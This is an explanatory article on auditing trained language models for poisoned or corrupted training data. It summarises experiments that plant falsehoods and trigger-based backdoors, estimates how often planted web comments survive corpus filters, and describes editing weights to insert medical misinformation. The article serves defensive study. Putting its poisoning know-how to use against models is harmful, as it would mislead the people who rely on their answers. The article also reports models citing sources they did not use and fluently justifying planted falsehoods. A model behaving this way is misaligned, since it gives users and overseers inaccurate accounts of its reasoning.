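# Auditing a trained language model for poisoned or corrupted data by checking its confident claims against their sources

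## How a false statement gets into a model, and what an audit after training looks for

An audit of a trained language model for bad data starts with a false claim the model makes confidently and traces it back to the documents that probably caused the error. The auditor then judges those documents by their content, how they have changed over time and whether anyone has disputed them. The audit happens after training, when it is too late to keep the bad text out, and the auditor often has no access to the training text.

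A language model is a program that generates text by predicting what is likely to come next. It learns this ability, and most of the facts it can state, from its training corpus, the text its developer trains it on. FineWeb, a public collection of web text for training models, contains 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), according to *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of research on where models' data comes from (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026). Training adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until its predictions fit the corpus. This makes a statement in the corpus a more likely answer to a matching question, whether or not the statement is true. The weights don't record which documents shaped them, which causes most of the difficulty of an audit.

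Much of the text reaches developers as snapshots, which are copies of a website from one date. Wikipedia regularly publishes snapshots of all its content, and the organisation Common Crawl publishes snapshots of large parts of the public web. Later changes to a live page do not reach a model trained on the snapshot. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that a false Wikipedia edit that is live at the moment of copying stays in the snapshot permanently, even though volunteers undo vandalism on the site within a few minutes on average.

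Poisoning means deliberately placing text where it will enter a training corpus and change what the model says or does. Corruption is accidental and includes scanning errors, honest mistakes and hoaxes that nobody noticed. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced one such accident, the nonsense term "vegetative electron microscopy", to two papers from the 1950s. The scanning process had joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. Decades later the term appeared in Iranian papers, apparently through a translation error, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. Some language models now produce it too. An auditor can seldom tell from a single false sentence whether anyone meant harm, so they look for poisoning and corruption together and consider motive only once they know the page's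 history.

### Four explanations of one wrong answer

Suppose a model is asked how many bells hang in the church tower at Marrowby, an invented village. The true number is eight, but the model confidently answers "six".

The answer may be a learned falsehood, a false claim that the model makes because its training text contained it. Perhaps the encyclopedia page on Marrowby gave the number as six for three weeks, because of a prank or a misread parish leaflet, and a snapshot was taken during that time. Models do learn errors this way. In the experiments in *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), eight models trained on false documents chose the planted answer to direct questions at least 95.8% of the time. The evidence for a learned falsehood is a document with the same wrong number, dated before the training cutoff (the date after which no text entered the corpus) and preferably in the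 corpus itself.

Or nobody ever wrote the number down, and the model gave six because it is a plausible count for a village church. That would be a hallucination, meaning a false claim that no training text made. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for any plausible falsehood, but an auditor needs the narrower sense, because only a learned falsehood has a source to find. The paper's main result concerns using a model to sort valid statements from errors, by whether it gives each statement a high or a low probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice its rate of mistakes in that sorting task, even if the training corpus contains no errors. A confident false answer is therefore not, by itself, evidence of bad data.

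Asking a model the same question several times helps to separate a guess from a learned falsehood. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the true date is in autumn. If a model gives the number of Marrowby's bells as six, then five, then ten, there is probably no source page to look for.

A model's consistent answer of "six" is weaker evidence of a false document than it seems, because a model can favour one number when it guesses, and may well do so for the bells in a village tower. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates wrong answers that become right under a different phrasing from wrong answers that recur whatever the phrasing, but recurrence alone does not show that a false document caused the error. Agreement between different models has the same weakness. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*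 (2026), a study of code generation in the programming language Rust, 55% of the invented module names came from more than one model. The study suggests that a gap in the training data leads different models into similar confusions, so their agreement need not come from a shared false source.

The tower may also have held six bells until last spring, when a foundry added two. In that case the training text was right on the day of the snapshot, and the answer is out of date. An old copy of the page and a dated record of the change would show this. The developer's published cutoff is only a rough guide to how old the model's information is. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured which versions each model predicted best. The RedPajama models predicted the 2019 versions best, although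 their corpus included a Wikipedia snapshot from March 2023. New web crawls contain many old copies of pages, and the software that removes duplicates misses near-identical ones. So the model might still answer "six" even if Marrowby's two new bells were added several years before the cutoff.

The remaining possibility is that the model retrieved web pages while answering and took the number from a tourist site. The error is then in the page and need not be in the weights. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, reported that AI-generated search results falsely claimed President Trump had died of rabies. Dellinger attributed this partly to the AI tool muddling several sources together and partly to a Reddit group that writes misinformation for AI models to absorb. Such text can reach readers through search without entering a training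 corpus.

Switching off web search is the simplest test for retrieval. If the model still answers "six", the weights can produce it unaided; otherwise, a page probably supplied it. An auditor who controls the retrieved text can run a finer test, which *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) calls counterfactual value substitution. The auditor changes "six" to "nine" throughout the retrieved passages, including their titles, and asks again. The new answer shows whether the model took the number from the passages ("nine") or from its weights ("six").

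### The page a model cites and the page it learned from

Asking the model where it got the number settles very little. The model will give a cited source, which is the page it names in support of the claim. The auditor is looking for the training source, which is the document in the corpus from which the model learned the claim. These may be the same document, but they don't have to be.

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) defines the distinction formally. An attribution pairs a claim *z* with a source *s* from a collection *D* if a score *v(z, s)* reaches a chosen threshold. For corroborative attribution, the score measures whether the source supports the claim, and *D* can be any library. For contributive attribution, it measures how far the source influenced the model's output, and *D* is the training data.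 A parish website that lists six bells corroborates the Marrowby answer even if it went online a year after the training cutoff and so could not have influenced the model.

Citations can mislead even when the cited page is in the model's context. Abbas and colleagues ran their substitution test on six open models and found that 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could test came from the weights. The four larger models still cited a retrieved passage for 89% to 100% of those claims, about as often as for claims that did come from the passages. The rates depend on the set-up. For one mid-sized model, the share from the weights was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years from the true one and 16.3% when it was more than a century away, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) describes the mechanism as post-rationalisation,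 in which the model already has an answer and finds a document that agrees with it.

Hohensinner and colleagues make a related distinction between two ways of attaching sources to answers. Provenance-preserving attribution keeps track of the source while the answer is generated. Their standard example is a retrieval system, which records the text it passes to the model. Provenance-inferring attribution looks for justifying sources after the answer exists, for instance by a web search. They write that methods of this second kind "do not genuinely trace sources to results". The results of Abbas and colleagues suggest that the survey slightly overstates how well retrieval preserves provenance, since the record shows which passages the model received but not which it used.

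An audit after training nearly always infers provenance. If the auditor finds an old page with six bells on it, that page is a candidate source. The auditor then needs evidence that the page had the number before the cutoff, that it probably entered the corpus, and that few other pages had the number. Evidence of influence is not enough either, because methods that score influence can pick out training documents whose content has nothing to do with the claim, as Worledge and colleagues point out. A convincing training source must contain the falsehood and show some sign of having shaped the answer.

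### Why auditors start with niche topics

Thousands of pages describe Tower Bridge in London, so one wrong page will rarely decide what a model answers about it. An obscure subject like Marrowby might have two pages, one copied from the other, so a single false sentence can be most of what the corpus contains about it. The sentence is also more likely to survive, because hardly anyone who knows the subject reads the page. Wikipedia's average of a few minutes for undoing vandalism is probably a poor guide to an article with a dozen visitors a month. Obscure subjects are easier to audit too, because an auditor can read the handful of candidate sources and their full histories in an afternoon.

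Because the audit focuses on rare facts, hallucination is the strongest rival explanation to bad training data for the false claims it finds. *RPDR* (2026) notes that models memorise rare facts poorly and tend to mix them up with better-known ones.

The audit also doesn't cover popular misconceptions, which hundreds of pages repeat, or campaigns that flood the web with one claim about a famous person. Plain factual questions won't reveal poisoning that takes effect only when a particular phrase appears in the prompt, or text that slants a model's judgments without stating anything false. Auditors also can't use a model's errors about village churches to estimate how often it is wrong about medicine.

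### The steps, and who can carry them out

In order, the auditor has to:

1. Choose narrow questions with checkable answers that few documents contain.
2. Ask them with web search off, so that the answers come from the weights.
3. Repeat each question in fresh conversations and in different wordings, and note which wrong answers hold steady.
4. Isolate the claim, by cutting the answer down to one statement that is either true or false.
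5. Find candidate sources that contained the claim before the training cutoff.
6. Read the history of each candidate to see when the claim appeared, who added it and whether anyone removed it.
7. Judge which of the four explanations fits best, and how firmly the evidence supports it.

An outside user with only a chat window can attempt all of this, though finding the sources involves guesswork. Snoswell and colleagues show roughly how far an outsider can get. They gave several models fragments of the original 1950s papers to complete. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently supplied "vegetative electron microscopy", while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. They then compared what was public about each model's training data and concluded that the phrase most likely came from Common Crawl, a collection of millions of gigabytes. They could not narrow the source further, let alone to a particular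 page, because many developers refuse to disclose their data in detail. They were also lucky that the phrase is nonsense that hardly anyone would write independently. "Six bells" would be harder to trace because it could come from anywhere.

If a model's training data is public, a researcher can check whether it contained the answer to a question. Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026) did this for Pythia in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*. For each of about 51,000 trivia questions, they searched the corpus for documents containing both the answer and the question's key terms, and had a second language model judge up to 100 of them for relevance. If none passed, they searched again by similarity of meaning. The second model's judgments matched those of human annotators 82.8% of the time, so the labels contain some error. An earlier method treated a question as beyond a model's knowledge unless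 the model answered it correctly every time, but they found the answer in the corpus for 94.7% of the questions that method ruled out. An auditor should be equally cautious about concluding from inconsistent answers alone that the corpus contained nothing about Marrowby.

Finding a document in the corpus does not prove that the model learned the claim from it. *Towards Tracing Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyurek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term "fact tracing" for the harder problem of identifying which training examples a model learned a fact from. On the paper's benchmark, a standard keyword search that did not use the model identified the right examples more precisely than methods designed to measure each example's influence on the model.

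The developer holds the complete corpus and the weights, and can also prepare for an audit before training begins. Pang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Sourcing*, contrast methods that embed markers in the data or the model beforehand with methods that infer a source afterwards. Markers give explicit, checkable attribution but require the developer to change data preparation or training, while inference works on any existing model but yields only probabilities. *DebugLM* (2026) takes the marker approach, tying source tags to portions of the training data during training so that the model can report the origin of its own output. A developer who trained a model without such tags also has to infer sources afterwards, but can search the complete corpus to do so.

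## Experiments with planted falsehoods: do they show up when the model is asked?

This kind of audit can only find falsehoods that the model repeats when asked. Nobody can measure how many falsehoods an audit misses in a commercial model, because nobody has a list of those in the training corpus. Researchers therefore plant false text themselves. They train one model on it, train a second model the same way without it, and ask both the same questions. They need the second model because any extra training can change a model's answers.

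Most of these experiments use far more false text than one bad web page would contain, which should make the planted claims easier to find than in an ordinary audit.

### How much planted text reaches the corpus

False text on the web has to get through the developer's filters before a model can learn from it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment under a web page would get that far. They posted nothing on real sites. Instead they took pages from Common Crawl, swapped real comments for planted ones, and ran the pages through the filters behind Dolma 3, a public training corpus. Their estimate multiplies three probabilities:

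P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of 181,857 pages. The software that reduces a web page to plain text kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Three successive filters, for document form, language and quality, then let through 28.8%, 40.4% and 47.1% of the pages that reached them, or 5.5% overall. Multiplying the comment-section, text-extraction and overall filter rates gives 0.13% of pages. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, but the planted comments averaged only 37.5 words, so their share of the text would be much smaller.

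If an auditor finds a false comment under an old page, the chance that the comment reached a corpus like this one is about 4% (0.719 × 0.055). This calculation leaves out the first factor because the page is already known to have comments. One such comment is a weak candidate for a training source unless the same claim also appeared elsewhere.

The 0.13% is probably too high for an attacker without accounts on the sites. In a separate count by Graf and colleagues, fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments accepted them from unregistered users. The last factor also comes from a single developer's filters. Those filters do little to single out falsehoods. Pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often (7.2%) than pages with planted ones, and a test comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed every filter.

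Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text into cleaner prose before training. To imitate this, Graf and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini paraphrase 300 pages containing planted claims that one company or product was better than another. The claim survived in 65.3% of the pages, while poison made of random characters survived in about 1%. Ordinary false sentences are therefore the poison most likely to survive, but they may be reworded before they reach the corpus, so an auditor who searches for the original sentence could miss them.

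Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, whatever the size of the model or the corpus. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when a particular phrase, the trigger, is in the prompt. Hardly any other text in the corpus shows what should follow a meaningless trigger, but true statements elsewhere in the corpus usually contradict a false claim. An auditor therefore can't infer much from the figure of 250 about how many false pages it would take to change a model's answer about the bells of Marrowby.

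### Whether planted claims survive the rest of training

Developers first pre-train a chatbot on the corpus, then post-train it on example conversations to teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Post-training could in principle erase a planted claim that the model learned in pre-training.

For *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. In one of their four attacks, the poison was conversations that always favoured one product over another or always gave the wrong answer to a factual comparison, for example that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. There were 100 comparisons, each with 40 phrasings for training and 10 held back for testing. After post-training, the poisoned models still favoured the planted answers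 more than clean models did, on the held-back phrasings and without any trigger. Two of the other attacks also persisted, but the one that tried to make models comply with harmful requests did not.

The dose was large, since a tenth of a percent of 100 billion tokens is 100 million, or about a million for each comparison if the researchers spread them evenly. They also report an effect that persisted at 0.001% for an attack that makes the model produce gibberish after a trigger, but they didn't test false beliefs at doses below 0.1%.

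Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company in each of three pairs, such as Boeing over Airbus, in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. They then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to the answer favouring that company. Before post-training, the largest model did so in 63.7% of test comparisons when 0.001% of tokens were poison and in 71.5% when 0.1% were, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After post-training, the rate was 54.0% at the higher dose and 51.3% for a clean model. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect it had before post-training, and the two largest kept less than 15%.

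Larger models may therefore shed more of a planted preference in post-training, but I would not lean on that trend as a general rule.

Zhang and colleagues saw no clear pattern by size in models up to 7 billion weights, and the trend is based on three pairs of companies. The small remaining effect is a problem for an audit, because someone who asked the largest model a handful of questions about Boeing and Airbus would hardly notice a shift of under three points, even though the planted text was in the corpus.

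### When a false answer replaces a true one

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, worked with finished models that had mostly learned the right answers already. They continued the training of four Qwen2.5 models, the largest with 7 billion weights, on text about 52 well-established facts in the style of news reports, forum posts and encyclopedia entries. In part of this text the fact was wrong: a hockey puck became a ball, for instance. For each question *x* they compared the probability of the true answer *y⁺* with that of the false answer *y⁻*:

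ΔLL = log p(*y⁺* | *x*) − log p(*y⁻* | *x*)

A positive value means that the model favours the truth, and a negative one that it favours the planted answer.

When a tenth of the text was false, the models gave the planted answer 5–9% of the time. The rate rose to 27–33% when half was false, and to more than 55% when nine-tenths or more was false. The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for everything from half upwards, but its detailed results don't support that. Unclear answers stayed at roughly 25–35% throughout, so the planted answers were replacing other clear answers. An auditor therefore can't rely on unclear answers to reveal a learned falsehood.

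Common, concrete facts shifted most, while specialised and dated ones held up better. Niche topics may still be worth auditing, because Churina and colleagues gave every fact the same exposure to false text, and the models could draw on true answers from their original training. A false claim about Marrowby may have no true answer to compete with.

Asking the models for their reasons didn't expose the planted answers either. Early in the extra training, the models backed them with fluent explanations, such as that helium has four protons. Later the explanations broke down into repetition, but the false answers remained. The models converged on the planted answer when asked in English, but gave more unclear answers to the same questions in Russian. A claim that a model makes firmly in one language but less clearly in another may deserve a closer look, though weak Russian alone could produce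 the same pattern.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false claims in models by training them on documents that treated the claims as true. They then disputed the claims and set the models tasks that depended on them. Many of the claims withstood these tests, but those that contradicted basic knowledge of the world were fragile. A planted claim that a village tower has six bells doesn't contradict basic knowledge, so asking the model "are you sure?" probably won't change its answer.

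### Standard tests and a medical fact-checker

Developers usually judge models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a training corpus with medical misinformation. Models trained on this corpus were more likely to spread medical errors, but they matched clean models on standard medical benchmarks.

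An experiment in *Misinformation Without Triggers* helps to explain how a benchmark can miss planted falsehoods. The researchers trained a model on documents that put the spleen on the wrong side of the body. The model then favoured the false answer on all 12 of their test questions about the spleen's position. MMLU, a benchmark with 14,042 multiple-choice questions, mentions the spleen in only six of them. Two of those are about its position, and the model answered both correctly. Thin coverage therefore only partly explains the miss, since even the questions on the right subject failed to reveal the falsehood.

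The poisoned model scored eight points lower on MMLU than the original model, but most of that loss came from the extra training. A control model, trained on matching documents with the spleen in the right place, lost only 0.2 points less. An auditor who compared only the scores before and after training would have blamed the misinformation for the loss.

Alber and colleagues propose checking what a model writes instead of relying on its test scores. Their screen compares medical statements in the output with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between terms, such as a drug and the disease it treats. It caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines recall *R*, the share of harmful content that the screen catches, with precision *P*, the share of its alarms that are correct:

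F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Putting in the two published figures gives a precision of about 80%, so roughly one alarm in five was false.

With the screen, an auditor doesn't have to guess in advance which fact is wrong, as they would when writing a list of questions. But the screen doesn't show where an error came from, and it would flag a hallucination as readily as a learned falsehood. It also needs a database that covers the subject, and while there are good ones for medicine, there probably aren't for a subject like village bell towers.

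### A planted fact inside a decision

People often ask for a summary or recommendation that depends on a fact, rather than for the fact itself. *Misinformation Without Triggers* uses a guessing game to measure how much a planted falsehood affects decisions that depend on it.

The researchers further trained eight models on statements about capital cities. For each target country, they added 1,000 statements naming a false capital, such as Berlin for France. Control models received true statements in the same positions. The direct test compared the probabilities that the models gave the true and false capitals as answers to a simple prompt.

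The game works as follows:

1. A board shows eight city cards: the true capital, the false one and six others.
2. The model, which doesn't see the board, answers seven yes-or-no questions. Each asks whether the country's capital is one of four named cities.
3. A fixed rule picks the card that best fits the seven answers. The choice of questions lets the rule find the right card even if one answer is wrong.

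The rule never changes, so the pick can differ only if the answers differ. The table gives results in percent, with the control model first and the poisoned model second.

| Model | False capital favoured in the direct test | False capital picked in the game | True capital picked in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 → 21.3 | 56.5 → 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0 | 1.6 → 5.6 | 88.7 → 85.1 |
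| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2 | 1.8 → 4.9 | 91.4 → 87.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4 | 2.4 → 6.8 | 84.7 → 79.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 1.1 → 2.8 | 95.8 → 88.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6 | 3.1 → 13.4 | 88.1 → 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 0.3 → 2.7 | 99.4 → 96.1 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8 | 2.6 → 6.4 | 84.2 → 78.9 |

The false capital dominated the direct test in every model, yet its share of picks in the game rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Part of this gap arises because the game's rule corrects isolated errors. But changing the form of the question hid much of the planted fact even before the rule had any effect. On a single yes-or-no question that separated the two capitals, the smallest poisoned model favoured the false side on 42.4% of boards, compared with 27–29% for clean models.

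Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but it picked the false capital only 10.3 points more often. Most of the new errors were other cities, which can happen when some answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one. If the poisoned data gave Berlin as the capital of France and the game produced Madrid, an auditor searching for documents that named Madrid as the capital would find none.

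#### Facts that pass the direct test

A model can also answer a direct question correctly even though false statements have changed its decisions. In a version with 500 false and 465 true statements per country, the two smallest Qwen models each still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, so an audit by direct question would pass those cases. But the same cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the smaller model's pick moved from the true capital to the false one, and 12 of 18 for the larger model. Two clean models with different random seeds differed in this way on an average of only 3 boards at the smaller size and 1.5 at the larger. The samples are small, and the researchers leave open how well the pass-or-fail result predicts the size of the effect on decisions.

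The false statements also shifted the probabilities for facts the models still answered correctly. In the smaller model, the true capital's average lead over the false one shrank from 18.4 to 0.15 in log-probability per token. At a lower dose, with 999 false statements split among all the target countries, neither model wrote a false capital in reply to any of 55 prompts, but the probability of the false answer's first token rose from below 1% to about 13%. An auditor with access to the weights could see these shifts even when every chat reply was correct.

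Comparing the probabilities of the true and false capitals can also miss a planted falsehood. In some tests a model wrote the false capital even though the true one scored higher, but the reverse never happened. The wording of the request also affected the results. When the researchers asked a poisoned Llama model for just the name of the city, it gave the false capital in 1 of 12 answers by a strict count, and in 6 by a looser count that accepted full sentences. When they asked for one factual sentence, it asserted the false capital in 11 of 12.

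Asking a model to state an intermediate step can expose a falsehood that asking only for the final answer misses. One poisoned model, asked for the currency of Chile's capital, correctly answered the Chilean peso. When the prompt told it to name the capital first, it wrote Berlin and then the euro. Only four prompts in one model met all the researchers' conditions for this test, so it shows that the effect exists but gives little evidence of how common it is.

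#### After someone corrects the fact

A developer who learns of a false claim might train the model on the correct one. In one experiment with a small Qwen model, the model chose the true capital in 96.4–100% of direct comparisons after this training. But it picked the right card in only 10.8% of games, slightly below the 12.5% expected by chance on a board of eight. A clean model given the same extra training picked the right card in 88.4% of games.

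After correction, the model picked the planted capital on only 25 of 825 boards, and its yes-or-no answers had become nearly uninformative, so its poor play doesn't show that it still held the false fact. The result also depends on the set-up. In this experiment, the poison had replaced the true statements. When the researchers instead added false statements beside the true ones, game accuracy after correction was 82.7%, down from 88.8%. Other models lost the ability to play even though they had never been poisoned. Correcting an answer therefore doesn't guarantee that the abilities that depend on it will recover, but poor performance afterwards doesn't necessarily mean that the falsehood remains.

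The evidence suggests that when an audit only asks questions, a consistent false answer gives the auditor something to trace, but a correct answer rules out very little. Putting the same fact into a short briefing or a two-step question gives a learned falsehood more chances to appear, but it also creates more chances for hallucinations. The auditor therefore needs a comparison model or an independent source before treating the new errors as signs of bad data.

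### A false story that outlives its number

The capital experiments planted artificial sentences, but *Misinformation Without Triggers* also uses real posts from Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had actually taken legal action, including cautions, against 183 people, and had charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose.

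The researchers trained three copies of a Qwen model on the false posts, three on corrected versions and three on neutral text. The false posts supplied 100 short passages, 1.76% of the training tokens. Each copy answered 12 requests for summaries, opinions or briefings, giving 36 answers per condition.

Models trained on the false posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of their 36 answers, compared with 3 after training on the corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 answered requests that mentioned neither arson nor deliberate fires. The count varied across the three runs, at 5, 2 and 8 out of 12, but neither control condition exceeded 1 of 12 in the main comparison.

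Only 7 of the 15 answers gave the number 183. Others reported 13, 18 or 133 arrests. An auditor who searched for "183" would have missed more than half of the answers that contained the false story.

A second experiment tested the wrong number and the wrong wording separately and found that the model could learn either error without the other. When passages described "arrests for arson" but gave the correct count of 24, 58.3% of answers still claimed arrests. When passages gave 183 but described charges, no answers claimed arrests, although 41.7% repeated the number.

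The models trained on false posts also repeated the false number less often as training went on. When asked how many people police had charged over deliberate fires, they at first answered 183 in 22 of 48 replies, and later in only 3. Their replies were still too high. When the researchers applied cut-offs of 50 and 100, both above the true count of 24, wrong outcomes rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96. Some of that rise can't come from the false posts, because models trained on neutral text also went from 55 wrong outcomes to 68.

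Wrong numbers were generally poor evidence of a false source. The models trained on corrected posts misstated the number of charges in 18 of 36 answers, against 17 of 36 for those trained on the false posts. The wrong answer was often 14 instead of 24. The claim about arrests did distinguish the two groups. An auditor should therefore record who supposedly did what, as well as the figure, and look for sources that link the same people to the same acts, even if their numbers differ. In the Marrowby case, a story that the parish sold two bells might be easier to trace than the bare answer "six".

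The bushfire experiment also supports testing with web search off. When the researchers put the correct legal distinctions into the prompt, the arrest claims disappeared from all 12 answers they checked. The weights hadn't changed, so the model could presumably make the same claims again without that text in the prompt.

### Poison without a matching false statement

Some poison changes a model's behaviour without planting a false fact that a question could uncover. In one of Zhang and colleagues' attacks, poisoned models produced gibberish up to 100% of the time when the prompt contained a trigger. Their output otherwise looked no different from a clean model's.

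In that case the corpus at least contains examples of the bad behaviour. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can also learn harmful behaviour indirectly, from pre-training text that looks harmless. Searching the corpus for the behaviour would then find no match.

Checking documents one at a time has a related weakness. Some poisoned text might do little by itself but create a backdoor when the corpus also contains certain clean text. The combination would then be the cause, and an auditor would have no reason to suspect the clean text.

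A false fact can also enter a model without any training document. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, inserted false medical claims by editing about 1.1% of a model's weights. They tested 1,025 such claims. The altered models favoured the false answers even when the question was reworded, but predicted text in general as well as before. Questioning the model can reveal this tampering, but a search for the source page will fail because there isn't one. Anyone can alter an openly available model and upload it again, so an auditor working with a downloaded copy should first compare its files with the developer's originals.

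## Evidence from the answers alone: choosing questions and measuring confidence

Unlike researchers who planted falsehoods themselves, an ordinary auditor doesn't know which questions will expose a false claim. How the auditor chooses questions determines whether the audit can estimate how common false claims are. Asking each question many times shows how confident the model is in its answer, but this confidence is weaker evidence of where a claim came from than one might expect.

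### Random topics or suspicious ones

To estimate how often false training text causes wrong answers, the auditor needs a defined list of topics, such as every church in a county's register of bell towers. A random number generator picks churches from the list, and every question has the same form, so the auditor's hunches don't affect which questions are asked. Suppose the auditor asks 300 questions, traces the wrong answers, and attributes 3 of them to false training text. The estimated rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2% to 2.9%. This estimate applies only to that list and that kind of question.

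The auditor could instead target topics where someone gains from a false answer, such as a little-known food supplement, a disputed inheritance or the biography of a minor businessman. This probably finds more poisoning per question, but the share of bad answers among these topics can't be used to estimate the share among topics in general. It also tends to miss corruption such as scanning errors, which occur whether or not anyone gains from them.

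In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) makes a similar point about tests that try to provoke harmful output. The rate a tester observes depends on the model and on how the tester prompts and scores it.

An auditor can do both if they count the results separately. They can also give suspicious topics a higher chance of selection and correct for it afterwards. For example, if supplements are ten times as likely to be selected as other topics, each bad answer about a supplement counts a tenth as much in the estimate.

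### How many questions it takes

If a fraction *p* of the topics on the list would produce a bad claim, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The table gives this chance for three rates. Its last column gives the highest rate still plausible, at 95% confidence, if the auditor finds nothing.

| Checks | Rate of 1 in 100 | Rate of 1 in 1,000 | Rate of 1 in 10,000 | Upper bound if none found |
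|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% | 0.10% |

At a rate of 1 in 1,000, 300 checks will probably find nothing. A 95% chance of finding at least one case takes 2,995 checks. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the same figure for software that reads financial documents. That many checks is feasible if the register already lists the true number of bells, because a script can compare the answers and only the mismatches need tracing.

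The same formula gives the upper bound. If the true rate is *p*, the probability that *n* checks find no false claims is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*, a result Kaur traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. So even if 300 checks find no false claims, the model could still make a false claim on one topic in every hundred.

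The bound covers only errors that the check can recognise. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a system for estimating how many database records match a description, similarly states that its own version of the bound holds only if the system's filter would flag every true match. If an auditor's questions expose only half of the bad claims, and 1 in 1,000 claims is bad, the chance that 300 checks find at least one falls from 26% to 14%, and the upper bound doubles to about 6/*n*. The share that the questions expose is usually unknown, but it is below 100% because direct questions miss falsehoods that show up only in a model's decisions. The formula also assumes independent checks. Ten questions about each of 30 villages provide less evidence than one question about each of 300 villages, since one bad page could spoil all ten answers about a village.

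Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change someone's view of the error rate. A clean result on 520 questions multiplies the odds that the rate is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000 by only 0.77, while a single bad answer among them multiplies those odds by 1.54. A clean result is stronger evidence about common errors, cutting the odds of 1 in 100 over 1 in 200 by a factor of nearly 14. A few hundred random questions can therefore give reasonable assurance that bad claims aren't common on the list. For rare ones, an auditor with a small budget may do better to look for a single case and trace it properly.

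### Asking for confidence and reading probabilities

The easiest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for a percentage. Stated confidence is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the result *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

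Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including questions about the exact wording of well-known books. Lower scores are better, and guessing among four options while always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875. The two best models scored 0.103, but five of the 15 did worse than guessing, and the worst scored 0.367. Newer models were not always better calibrated. All 15 are older than today's leading models, so the exact scores are out of date, but the spread is a good reason to test the model being audited.

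Stated confidence is even less informative in small models. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion weights state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Models may contain better information about their accuracy than they report. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a pattern in models' internal activity that tracked their accuracy well but was almost unrelated to the confidence they stated. Only an auditor with access to the weights can use that pattern.

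Token probability is the probability the model assigns to each token of its answer as it writes. It separates right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does, at least in small models, but some commercial services don't reveal it. It also combines doubt about the fact with doubt about the wording, since the model splits probability between equivalent answers such as "six" and "there are six bells".

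Post-training makes calibration worse, and most people use post-trained models in the standard chat format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six models before and after training to follow instructions. The training raised the average calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, by 13.1%, and the chat format added another 2.7%.

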